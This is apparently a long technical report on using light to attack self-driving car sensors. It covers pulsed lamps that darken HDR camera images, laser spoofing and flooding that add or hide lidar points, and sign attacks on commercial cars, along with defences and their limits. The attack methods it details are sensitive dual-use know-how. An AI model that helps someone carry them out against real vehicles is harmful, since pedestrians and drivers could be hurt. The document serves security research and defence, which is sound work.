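Existing flare-removal software didn't help Faster R-CNN. Its average confidence was 0.59 with the best software, slightly lower than without any. Caracetamol's flare removal added only about 5 milliseconds per frame on desktop graphics cards.

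The improvement depends on the confidence threshold a car uses. The share of YOLOv3 detections with confidence above 0.8 fell from 24 to 7 per cent, although the full system would also keep the original detector's results. The evaluation measured confidence but didn't count false detections, so it doesn't show whether the retrained detectors report more cars that aren't there. The flare remover's training data included images from the same YouTube collection, which may have made the results better than they would be on new footage.

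The connection to the Tesla crashes is unproven. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, told the team it knew of some driver-assistance systems that hadn't responded appropriately to emergency flashing lights. This supports the view that the problem is real but doesn't identify the cause. On their project page, Feldman and colleagues say "We do not know" whether the effect could explain the 16 crashes. Teslas may use different detectors and other sensors, and the paper describes driver distraction as a primary cause of the crashes.

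### Unequal exposures in an HDR image

Flashing light can also cause errors before the image reaches any detector. HDR fusion often relies on constant lighting across exposures. Domeke and colleagues' FLASH attack disrupts this with a pulsed lamp that adds more light to some exposures than to others.

Suppose a camera takes exposures of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pedestrian on a dark street might have brightness values of 2, 16 and 125 in the three exposures. Only the longest shows the pedestrian clearly. If a strong light pulse arrives during that exposure and raises the value to 255, the fusion software may discard that value as saturated and have to rebuild the pedestrian from the other two images, which are nearly black.

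A weaker pulse can also darken the result. Fusion software can estimate the true brightness of the scene, *E*, by dividing each exposure by its duration and taking a weighted average. If a pulse adds brightness *E*<sub>flash</sub> to exposure *k*, the estimate becomes

*E*′ = *E* + *E*<sub>flash</sub> × *w*<sub>*k*</sub>/Σ*w*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight of exposure *j*. With three equal weights and a flash three times as bright as the scene, the estimate doubles. The camera may then darken the whole picture to fit this false brightness into the range of the final image.

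The attacker doesn't need to know exactly when each exposure starts, because a long exposure is more likely to catch a pulse than a short one. The team tested eight cameras and compared the effects of pulses, steady light and random flashing on seven of them. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 50 per cent darker under pulses than under each of the other two kinds of light.

| Camera | Darker than under steady light | Darker than under random flashing | Main effect |
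|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 25.1% | Some frames went dark |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | The whole frame went dark |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0% | 19.7% | Varied with the comparison |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, without HDR | 27.0% | 30.3% | Mixed |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Brighter image |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Mostly brighter image |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Less contrast in places |

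HDR fusion can't account for all the darkening, because the Raspberry Pi HQ camera was not using HDR and its image still darkened in over a quarter of frames. HDR fusion does seem to contribute to the most extreme darkening, since the HQ image became at least 80 per cent darker in only 1 to 6.3 per cent of frames, compared with about a third for the Wyze.

In one comparison with the Wyze camera, the image was much darker under the pulses than under steady light, but only slightly darker than with no lamp. The median brightness was 9.0 under the pulses, 68.2 under steady light and 11.2 with no lamp. The camera still switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with the pulses, and in none of the trials under the other two lighting conditions.

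The effect was much weaker in brighter surroundings. In a simulation with the lamp 4 metres away, the strongest pulses darkened a night image by 80.2 per cent but changed a daytime image by only 3.5 per cent. With a real iPhone, 27 lux of ambient light reduced the median change in brightness by about 90 per cent.

### FLASH in a parked car

The eighth camera was a comma 3X, a device that runs openpilot. The team put the lamp 3 metres in front of the device, which was in a parked car. The part of the image showing a traffic cone became at least 50 per cent darker in 23 per cent of frames, and the contrast between the cone and its background fell by up to 90.8 per cent.

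That 23 per cent applies only to the cone. The image as a whole never darkened that much, and the areas showing a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter. In the median frame, even the cone's area was more than three times its normal brightness.

The pulses also affected openpilot's display, which normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red path when an object blocked the way. During the pulses it showed neither. The team couldn't see what the software had detected internally, and the car never moved, so the test doesn't show that openpilot would have hit the cone.

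The openpilot trials don't show that HDR fusion caused the change, because they had no comparison with steady light. Any strong lamp 3 metres from the camera might have caused similar glare. Some images contained a dark horizontal band, which could be a rolling-shutter effect.

### Rejecting the corrupted exposure

Domeke and colleagues propose checking the exposures before the camera combines them. Their software compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference. If one exposure differs too much, the software leaves it out and builds the image from the others.

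In 756 simulated attacks, it rejected every corrupted exposure and no clean ones. The median brightness error in the final image fell from 60.46 to 12.60 per cent.

The test was much simpler than real driving. It used only simulated night scenes, with three exposures per image, and the attack always corrupted just the longest one. An attack that affected two exposures would be harder to correct, because the software can reject only one. Oncoming headlights could also change the light between exposures and cause the software to reject an uncorrupted exposure.

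Leaving out the longest exposure also removes the best information about dark areas. In the earlier example, the software would reject the saturated image and have only the values 2 and 16 for the pedestrian. It could correct the picture's overall brightness without making the pedestrian easy to detect.

The prototype took a median of 109 milliseconds per image, so it could process only about nine images a second, though its code wasn't optimised for speed. Commercial cameras rarely let outside software inspect the separate exposures, so the manufacturer would have to build the check into the camera. Some newer sensors capture bright and dark detail at the same time instead of in sequence. The researchers don't expect FLASH to transfer directly to these sensors, but they didn't test one.

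## Laser pulses that add or remove lidar points

Glare and flashes that ruin a camera image have little effect on lidar, but another laser of the same wavelength can cause false readings because the receiver generally can't distinguish an outside pulse from a real echo.

Teslas have no lidar, so these attacks don't affect them. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, name Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu among the developers of highly automated cars that mostly combine lidar with cameras. Some driver-assistance cars also carry lidar, such as the L9, which the Chinese carmaker Li Auto launched in 2022 with a Hesai AT128 on the roof. Researchers later attacked this sensor at driving speed.

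### How an outside pulse moves a point

A lidar calculates distance as

*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the delay between the pulse and its echo. If a car is 40 metres ahead, its echo returns after 267 nanoseconds. If an outside pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds earlier and the lidar accepts it as the echo, the point appears 30 metres away, 10 metres too near.

The same pulse can also make the true point disappear. Many lidars keep only the strongest return from each direction, assuming that strong echoes come from nearby objects, so a powerful outside pulse replaces the real echo. The false point always lies in the direction the lidar was measuring, so the attacker can change only its distance.

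An attacker who waits for the lidar's pulse and sends one back can't create a point nearer than the attacking laser, because the reply arrives too late. To create a nearer point, the attacker must predict when the lidar will fire, which is possible with older lidars because they fire in a fixed sequence.

### From ghost walls to a false car

Jonathan Petit and colleagues, who also blinded a Mobileye camera in 2015, recorded a lidar's signal from a wall and replayed it with a delay. The lidar then detected two ghost walls, according to the survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021). The attack equipment was only about a metre away.

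In 2017, Hocheol Shin and colleagues synchronised their laser pulses with a Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning lidar that became the standard target for this research. This let them create false points closer to the lidar than their own equipment, but only about ten, according to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023). Shin's team also used a strong continuous beam to hide a metal plate about 40 centimetres wide for less than four seconds.

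Yulong Cao and colleagues found in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) that replaying false points never created an obstacle in Baidu's Apollo software. A real car 7 metres ahead returned many more points, over a much wider angle, than the replay produced. The team therefore used the detector's internals to search for a small pattern of points that the detector would accept as an obstacle. This produced a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) puts the success rate at 75 per cent.

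*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) followed with a black-box version that used up to 200 false points. A detector has to recognise distant and half-hidden cars, which return few points. The attackers exploited this by placing a similarly sparse pattern close to the lidar, and the detector detected it as a car.

### Hiding a pedestrian by moving points too close

Lidar is inaccurate at very short range, so the sensor and the driving software discard any point below a minimum distance. The VLP-16 discards points within 40 centimetres, and Apollo's software extends this to 90 centimetres. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) used this rule to remove real objects from the lidar data. Their laser produced strong false echoes inside the minimum distance. The lidar kept these instead of the weaker real ones, and the filter then removed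 them, leaving no points in that direction.

The attack reliably removed points across an angle of up to 45 degrees, or about 3,600 points. A gap with angle *θ* is 2*d* sin(*θ*/2) wide at distance *d*, so an 8-degree gap is 1.4 metres wide at 10 metres, enough to hide a pedestrian.

An attacker may not need to remove every point to hide an object. The team digitally deleted points from recorded road scenes containing 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles. Apollo's confidence fell below its detection threshold with a gap of 3 degrees for pedestrians and 15 degrees for vehicles. Removing all the points took about 8 and 24 degrees. Combining lidar with cameras didn't prevent the failure. With a 4-degree gap, three models that did so detected only 4 per cent of pedestrians, compared with 63 to 80 per cent without the gap.

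The physical tests used a VLP-16 at distances of up to 10 metres. When a pedestrian walked through the attacked area 4 metres in front of a stationary car, all their points disappeared. The team also drove a car at about 5 km/h toward a traffic cone, starting 5 metres away. The attack removed all the cone's points 83.6 per cent of the time. It removed at least 90 per cent of them 92.7 per cent of the time, which is the paper's headline result. These rates match 46 and 51 successes out of 55, so the result may be based on only a few seconds of data.

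The team also simulated the attack on Apollo at speeds of up to 32 km/h. The car could hit an obstacle that was hidden for only 40 per cent of the drive, because the car sped up while the road seemed clear. Once the obstacle reappears, a car braking at a rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 32 km/h and 6 m/s², that is 6.6 metres, excluding reaction time. The simulation assumed that the attack removed every point in the target area, which the moving tests didn't achieve.

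### Newer lidars and random timing

Nearly all this evidence came from one old sensor, the VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues compared nine lidars, three older and six newer. With better optics, they injected over 6,000 points into the VLP-16's data, enough to form the complete shape of a car or person, so an attacker no longer needed to find a sparse pattern that fooled the detector.

However, the team could draw a shape of their choice only on the VLP-16. The older VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, and the wide attacking beam hits both receivers, so false points always appear in pairs at the same distance. Newer models have features designed to prevent interference between lidars on neighbouring cars, and these features also make attacks harder.

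Timing randomisation varies the interval between laser shots. The attacker can't predict when the next shot will fire, so the false points land at random distances. The Livox Horizon varies its firing time over a range of 300 nanoseconds, which spreads the false points over 45 metres and prevents them from forming the intended shape.

In simulations without randomisation, an injected car fooled five detectors in 80 to 100 per cent of scenarios. With randomisation, the average for each detector fell to between 16 and 34 per cent. But the protection depended heavily on the training data. One detector trained on the nuScenes dataset still detected the false car every time, because it had learned to recognise a car from as few as ten points. Models trained this way were also among the hardest to hide a real car from, since greater sensitivity to sparse objects protects against hiding attacks,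 even though it makes false objects easier to create.

The simulations may also overstate the benefit of randomisation, because they used position errors about twice as large as the distance formula gives for the measured firing times. For the Robosense Helios, a typical timing variation of 5 nanoseconds should move a point by 0.75 metres, but the simulation used 1.5 metres.

Random timing does less to stop an attacker from hiding objects, because the attacker doesn't need to control where the displaced points go. Sato and colleagues fired pulses at the lidar so frequently that at least one arrived during every measurement. The real points then moved to random distances or disappeared. The table shows the results for seven of the lidars.

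| Lidar | Protection | Points removed | Share removed in the affected area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 5,358 | 78.1% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Paired lasers only | 8,778 | 72.2% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 43.8% |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 4,108 | 24.8% |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,200 | 79.9% |
| Intel RealSense L515 | Random timing | 206,000 | 91.3% |
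| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | 2.1% |

The Ouster result is weak evidence about the sensor's defences because the team had no laser that matched its unusual wavelength. The Helios average is low partly because the sensor covers an unusually tall area. Near the middle of its view, where cars and people appear, the attack removed about as large a share of points as on the other vulnerable sensors. In an outdoor test, flooding hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

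### Pulse fingerprinting

The XT32 resisted flooding because it uses pulse fingerprinting. It sends two pulses for each measurement and accepts an echo only if the gap between the two returning pulses is right. Flooding sometimes produces the right gap by chance, which is how the 113 points got through.

That was too few to hide a car for long. In a driving simulation at 40 km/h, flooding that began at least 18 metres from a stationary car caused a collision in every run with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios. None of the 70 attacked runs with the XT32 ended in a collision.

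Fingerprinting was much less useful against false objects. When about 100 points of an injected car got through, the detectors usually still detected it as a car, and the attack's success rate fell by only 3 per cent on average.

A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses, but eye-safety rules limit the laser's total power. If the lidar divides that power among *N* pulses, its range falls to roughly 1/√*N* of the original, so four pulses would halve the range.

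### Attacks at 60 km/h

Hitting a lidar on a fast car with a laser is much harder than hitting one on a test bench. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported doing so from up to 110 metres away, using a roadside laser that tracked the car automatically. A person drove the car at 10 to 60 km/h on a private road while the team tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane.

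The team used flooding against the Livox Horizon. For the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting, they developed an adaptive version that concentrates its pulses on the moments when the lidar scans the target, which gives more chances of matching the fingerprint.

The table compares how often each lidar's detector missed the pedestrian with and without the attack. The attack figures are for 60 km/h.

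| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attacked | AT128, no attack | AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the Horizon results, the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was within its stopping distance. At 60 km/h, that is about 20 metres of braking plus the distance the car covers before braking starts. Speed made no clear difference.

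The AT128 results are convincing only at longer distances. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack. Below 10 metres, it missed the pedestrian less often during the attack, which suggests that the close-range figures are unreliable. The team attributes the weaker close-range results to its equipment sometimes failing to pick up the lidar signal that the adaptive attack needs for timing.

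The adaptive attack also worked against the XT32, the sensor that had prevented every simulated collision. Indoors, it removed 96 per cent of the points in an area large enough to contain most road objects. Outdoors, it hid a real car 12 metres away with a 98 per cent success rate over 15 seconds. Both tests were stationary, so they don't show how well the attack would work on an XT32 in traffic.

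The team then tested the attacks on a small automated vehicle running Autoware with a VLP-32c lidar. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car, but under the flooding attack it hit the car at about 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there until the attack ended. These are among the few experiments in which light caused a real vehicle to make a dangerous driving decision, but the speeds were low, the lidar was an older model and the paper does not report the number of trials.

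The high-speed tests took place on a straight, flat road, and the team knew the lidar's height in advance. They didn't include Waymo's lidars, which aren't sold to the public. Zhang and colleagues expect removed points to cause a collision when the software relies mainly on lidar and the points stay missing almost continuously near the object.

### Shadows, gaps and impossible movement

A solid object blocks the laser, so the ground behind it should return no points. If an attacker fakes a car by injecting a few dozen points, many of the lidar's real pulses still pass between them and hit the road beyond. Software can therefore reject a detected car if the road behind it still returns points.

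This works less well as attackers inject more points. An attacker who replaces every echo in an area also erases the road behind the false car, which leaves a convincing shadow. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues showed that this is possible on the VLP-16, though they could not produce such a precise shape on any newer lidar.

A check for false objects can help an attacker hide a real one. CARLO, a defence from the 2020 black-box study, looks for laser returns from behind or inside a supposed vehicle. When Cao and colleagues removed most of a real car's points, CARLO sometimes rejected the rest as an attack. With CARLO in use, the average gap needed to hide a vehicle fell from 8.77 to 7.98 degrees.

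Shadows can also reveal a hidden object. If the attack removes a pedestrian's points, the ground behind the pedestrian still has no lidar points, so the software can look for a shadow with no object in front of it. Cao and colleagues' version of this check detected 91.2 per cent of simulated attacks but raised false alarms in 17.5 per cent of normal scenes, which would be almost two every second for a car whose lidar scans ten times a second.

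Their simpler method looks for any horizontal angle wider than 1 degree that contains no points. It detected all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 recorded ones, and correctly passed 99.98 per cent of about 7,480 normal scenes. The method was designed for attacks that leave a clean gap, so it would probably miss flooding, which scatters points instead. Flooding produces a patch of random points that rarely occurs in normal data. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest measuring that randomness and slowing the car when such a patch appears.

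False points can also mislead a car about its own position. Some vehicles locate themselves by matching each lidar scan with earlier ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) injected moving patterns of false points that disrupted this matching even in cities and indoors, where there are many real features to match. Their defence compares the matching result with readings from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without using light. If the lidar suggests the car has moved sideways but the inertial sensors measured no such movement, the software can reject the lidar's estimate.

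### Recovering the real echo

Detecting a jamming attack doesn't restore the points it removed, such as those from a pedestrian. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the real points from the full waveform, which is the lidar's recording of how the incoming light varies over time. The waveform still contains the weaker real echo, but the sensor normally discards it after choosing the strongest return.

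Many modern lidars measure several directions at once. An attacker's beam is wide enough to reach all the receivers, so it leaves the same pattern in each recording. Real echoes differ between recordings because they come from surfaces at different distances. The team's neural network, PULSAR-Net, uses this difference to identify and remove the attack pulses. The lidar then picks the strongest remaining peak.

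In simulation, subtracting the average of the recordings recovered at most 46 per cent of points, while PULSAR-Net recovered 82 to 90 per cent when the lidar measured at least four directions at once. Under a real flooding attack on a nearly production-ready lidar, the network restored 92 per cent of hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73 per cent in driving scenes at up to 30.5 km/h, although it had trained only on simulated attacks.

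A car that still misses about a quarter of the vehicles around it isn't safe to drive normally, but it may have enough information to slow down and stop. PULSAR-Net processed 32 scans a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a car's computer would have to run it alongside its other tasks. PULSAR-Net also requires the full waveform, which most lidars don't provide.

Another approach is to make the fingerprint harder to match. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, built a lidar chip designed to vary both the gap between two pulses and their relative strength. It accepts a pair of returns only if

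|Δ*t*<sub>received</sub> − Δ*t*<sub>sent</sub>| ≤ *τ* and |*r*<sub>received</sub> − *r*<sub>sent</sub>| ≤ *ε*.

Here Δ*t* is the gap between the two pulses, *r* is the strength of the first pulse divided by that of the second, and *τ* and *ε* are the allowed errors. Both pulses hit the same surface and weaken by the same proportion, so the ratio does not change. Flooding may match the gap by chance, but it must also match the ratio. The scheme still uses only two pulses, so it avoids the loss of range that a longer fingerprint would cause.

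In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, flooding made every measurement fail without the new check, while 73 per cent succeeded with it. However, the team applied the strength check after the attack, using recordings of two scans made at different laser strengths. They haven't yet shown that the chip can vary and check each pair in real time. They also note that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a different defence, since a faithful copy would preserve both the gap and the ratio.

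## From a misread frame to a wrong manoeuvre

Most of the experiments on cameras and lidar measured how often a model gave a wrong output, and few let a vehicle act on that output. A car can misread many frames and still drive correctly, or react dangerously to only a few errors. Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue for tests on real hardware in which the attacked software drives the vehicle, so that each wrong movement also changes what the camera records next.

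### What happens after a detection

How long a tracker keeps a missing object depends on its settings. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) report that Apollo adds an object after detecting it in four consecutive frames and deletes it after missing it in six. The figures are three and five for Autoware, and four and 40 for a research tracker. At 20 frames a second, Apollo would drop a missing sign after 0.3 seconds and the research tracker after 2 seconds. If an attack hides a sign in 95 per cent of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance of hiding it in six particular frames in a row is 74 per cent, but for 40 frames it is only 13 per cent.

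Wang, Xie and colleagues found that three of four commercial cars keep a sign in memory until they pass it, so hiding a sign that the car has already stored has no effect. The cars that read speed limits displayed the new limit only when they were halfway past the sign.

The effect of memory on attacks that alter a sign depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, which the team didn't test. An attack that fades at close range, as the rotating infrared display often did, would fail if the system uses its last reading of a speed-limit sign, but could succeed if it keeps the first.

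The planner then decides how to respond to the sign or object. Zimmer and colleagues expect a car to brake if it reads a 20 km/h limit where its map gives 80. They didn't test this, and a planner could just as well follow the map.

Some software also limits how hard it can tell the car to accelerate or brake. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives openpilot's limits as 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for braking. Half a second of braking at that limit slows a car by about 6 km/h, so a brief phantom would have little effect if the car stopped braking when the phantom vanished. A separate emergency braking system can brake much harder.

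Openpilot's neural networks predict a path directly from the camera images, without separate detection, prediction and planning stages, so there may be no wrong label to count. *AD²* (2026), a study of such end-to-end systems, instead defines an attack by its effect on the control signals. The altered images have to produce a sequence of commands that disrupts safe driving.

### Thirty frames and one detection

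Suppose a stop sign is in view for 30 frames and a single detection is enough for the car to store it. If an attack hides the sign in 95 per cent of frames and the frames are independent, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach with probability

0.95<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.21.

The attack therefore fails on 79 per cent of approaches. The same arithmetic helps an attacker who wants to create a sign, because a fake sign that the detector accepts in only 5 per cent of frames has a 79 per cent chance of entering the car's memory.

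These figures depend heavily on how many detections the car needs. If it needs four in a row, hiding the sign in 95 per cent of frames would work on more than 99.9 per cent of approaches, and the fake sign would almost never register.

For commercial cars, that number is unknown. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that showing a sign for one second was enough for the three cars with memory, but they didn't try anything shorter. They calculate the number of chances to store a sign as

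*m* = *d*/(*vt*),

where *d* is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time it needs to store a sign. For a car at 30 mph (48 km/h) that can detect a sign from 30 metres, *m* is about 2 if *t* is one second and about 45 if *t* is a twentieth of a second. The team's per-drive success rates average over this whole range, so they are rough estimates.

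Real frames aren't independent, because consecutive ones are nearly identical. An attack that hides the sign in 95 per cent of frames on average could therefore hide it for the whole approach on anywhere from 0 to 95 per cent of drives. The share would be 95 per cent if the attack worked in every frame of 19 drives out of 20 and in none of the other, and zero if it failed in one or two frames of every drive.

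Wang, Luo and colleagues found that detection failures can cluster strongly by distance. One printed pattern made the detector YOLOv5 miss a stop sign in 96.1 per cent of frames at 30 to 35 metres, 51.6 per cent at 25 to 30 metres and 11.8 per cent at 20 to 25 metres. Between 5 and 20 metres, the detector found the sign almost every time.

### Published sign attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four commercial cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they had borrowed or rented, and presented the work at the NDSS security conference in 2025. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the cars were among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two could read stop signs and three could read speed limits.

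All the attacks used printed patterns rather than light. The team reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign, computed the patterns on two public detectors and put them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. They ran the tests on the roof of a car park, where no map would include the signs, in daylight of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. A projected pattern like SLAP's would have been almost invisible in that light.

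The table compares the results on the cars with the success rates the original papers reported on models the attacker didn't know. Each combination of method, public detector, car and sign had three runs.

| Printed attack | Success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The average fell from 51.6 per cent to 6.67 per cent. The published rates were also a poor guide to which method would work, since the method with the highest rate failed on every car. In the two successful combinations, the patterns hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but neither hid the speed-limit sign from it.

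A combination that failed in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 60 per cent. The overall result is much more certain, because 28 of the 30 combinations failed every time. The team estimates that this result applies to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by all five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

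The cars also drove at only 5 mph (8 km/h), which made signs harder to hide. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph on an ordinary street, so it has about six times as long to detect the sign.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that sign memory is a major reason for the low success rate. When they tested the same three methods on six public models, the patterns hid the stop sign in 39.1 per cent of frames on average. When they allowed for memory, the patterns hid it in 12.6 per cent of drives, much closer to the result on the cars.

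But memory can't explain the differences between the cars. The only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the only car the attacks fooled had memory. Differences in the detectors and their training data probably mattered too.

Memory, by contrast, helps attacks that create fake signs. In a white-box test of SIB, hiding a sign succeeded in about three times as many frames as creating one. With memory taken into account, hiding succeeded on 45.1 per cent of drives and creating on 87.6 per cent. On models the attacker didn't know, the rates were 12.4 per cent for hiding and 64.2 per cent for creating.

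*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack on commercial cars that fits this pattern. The attack used an image generator to design prints that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a detector classifies as road signs. The prints succeeded 97 per cent of the time on the sign-recognition systems of two production brands. In a separate test of a whole driving system, they caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while older printed patterns never did. Creating a sign may be easier than hiding one, but it still requires a pattern that the car's detector classifies as a sign.

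The phantom tests on the Mobileye unit and the Tesla are the closest equivalent using light. A phantom copies a real sign, so it doesn't depend on a pattern transferring from one model to another. Showing it for a few hundred milliseconds was enough. Nobody has published a comparable test of projected hiding patterns on several production cars.

### Stop signs and pedestrians in simulation

Wang, Luo and colleagues studied the same gap in a 2023 paper at the computer-vision conference ICCV. They printed full-size stop signs with published patterns designed to hide them from detectors, filmed the signs from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often each detector found them at each distance. In a driving simulator, they then dropped detections at random according to these rates and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller like openpilot's.

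The patterns caused the detectors to miss the sign in up to 71.2 per cent of frames on average. But none of the patterns made the simulated car pass the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

The highest of these rates, for YOLOv2, overstates the pattern's effect. YOLOv2 is an old detector that never found even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. Five of the nine distance bands in the average lie beyond that point, and the test counted nearly every frame there as a success for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

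The other reason is that the patterns failed at the distances that mattered most. At 30 mph, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop. For the attack to work, the tracker has to lose the sign before the car gets that close, because after that the car can't stop in time. One pattern for YOLOv3 had a success rate of 53.1 per cent over the whole approach, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

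The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph, a car needs about 20 metres to stop at 6 m/s² but 36 metres at 3.4 m/s². An unmodified pattern for YOLOv5 never made the car run the stop sign with the harder braking, but with the gentler braking it did so in 20 per cent of trials using Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent using Autoware's.

The team then designed new patterns for the distances that affect whether the car stops. The average violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. The per-frame success rate rose much less; for YOLOv5, for example, it went from 41.0 to 62.3 per cent. A modest change in per-frame success can therefore accompany a large change in how the car behaves.

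Hiding a pedestrian was easier than hiding a stop sign. An existing pattern printed on a T-shirt caused a collision in 47 per cent of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned version in 82 per cent. The finding that published attacks had no effect on driving therefore holds for the stop-sign patterns but not for every hidden object.

### Emergency braking and the driver

Emergency braking systems estimate the time to a collision by dividing the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed. Suppose a car at 50 mph is 20 metres behind another at 30 mph. The time to collision is 2.2 seconds, and the system that Chen, Xiao and colleagues simulated would brake at full force. If an attack makes the gap look 38 metres longer, the apparent time rises to 6.5 seconds and the system doesn't brake at all.

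How much emergency braking helps therefore depends on where it gets its data. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, tested this with openpilot in a simulator. Their malware altered the camera images so that the car ahead seemed further away and openpilot sped up. The attack caused a collision in 48.7 per cent of runs when emergency braking had its own camera, 89.6 per cent when it used the altered images and 100 per cent when emergency braking was off.

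Timing also mattered. In runs with no emergency braking or driver, the same kind of image change caused a collision every time when the malware used the car's own speed and distance data to choose the moment, but only 3.5 per cent of the time when the moment was random. An attacker with a laser at the roadside would have to judge the moment from outside the car. The team also tried the attack on a real car, but only while it was parked, and the estimated distance to the car in front rose by an average of 16.2 metres.

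The 100 per cent figure probably underestimates how well an attentive driver would do. The simulated driver reacted to collision warnings, unexpected acceleration, speeding and visible changes in the camera picture, but not to the shrinking gap itself, which a person watching the road would have a good chance of noticing.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues also altered data digitally, but they changed the output of openpilot's network instead of the images. They used errors of the size that earlier studies had obtained with adversarial patches. The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react and also braked when the gap fell below a car's length. Without a driver or safety system to intervene, every attacked run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of these accidents that each measure prevented.

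| False value | Driver alone | Emergency braking with the false data | Emergency braking with independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car ahead | 40.0% | 19.2% | 100% |
| Steering curve | 48.3% | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| Both | 69.2% | 25.8% | 41.7% |

Independent emergency braking prevented every accident caused by the false distance but fewer than half of those caused by false steering, which it isn't designed to correct. When both values were false, adding independent emergency braking and openpilot's safety checks to the driver's interventions lowered the share of accidents prevented from 69.2 to 51.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to their decision to let emergency braking override the driver's steering.

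Faster driver reactions helped most with steering errors. A driver who reacted in 1 second prevented 77.5 per cent of those accidents, compared with 40 per cent for one who took 3.5 seconds. All these rates include some accidents unrelated to the attack, because openpilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, mostly when the car ahead braked suddenly.

Neither study used light, but the point about shared data applies to any light that disrupts a camera. If emergency braking relies on the same camera, one beam can affect both systems. Even an independent braking system wouldn't stop the car for a hidden stop sign unless it also detected an obstacle. Emergency braking may itself cause the dangerous manoeuvre if it responds to a phantom pedestrian.

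### How close the light experiments came to driving

The light experiments range from tests on cropped pictures to vehicles that braked or steered on their own.

| Kind of test | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signs cropped by hand | Zhong and colleagues' shadows, Sato and colleagues' infrared laser | Whether the detector would find and crop the sign |
| Light added to recorded video | Köhler and colleagues' stripes | How the camera would adjust to the light |
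| Real light, filmed from a moving car | SLAP, GhostStripe, *Rolling Colors*, Zimmer and colleagues | Whether driving software would act on the error |
| Parked device running its own software | Domeke and colleagues' FLASH test on openpilot | Whether the car would brake or steer wrongly |
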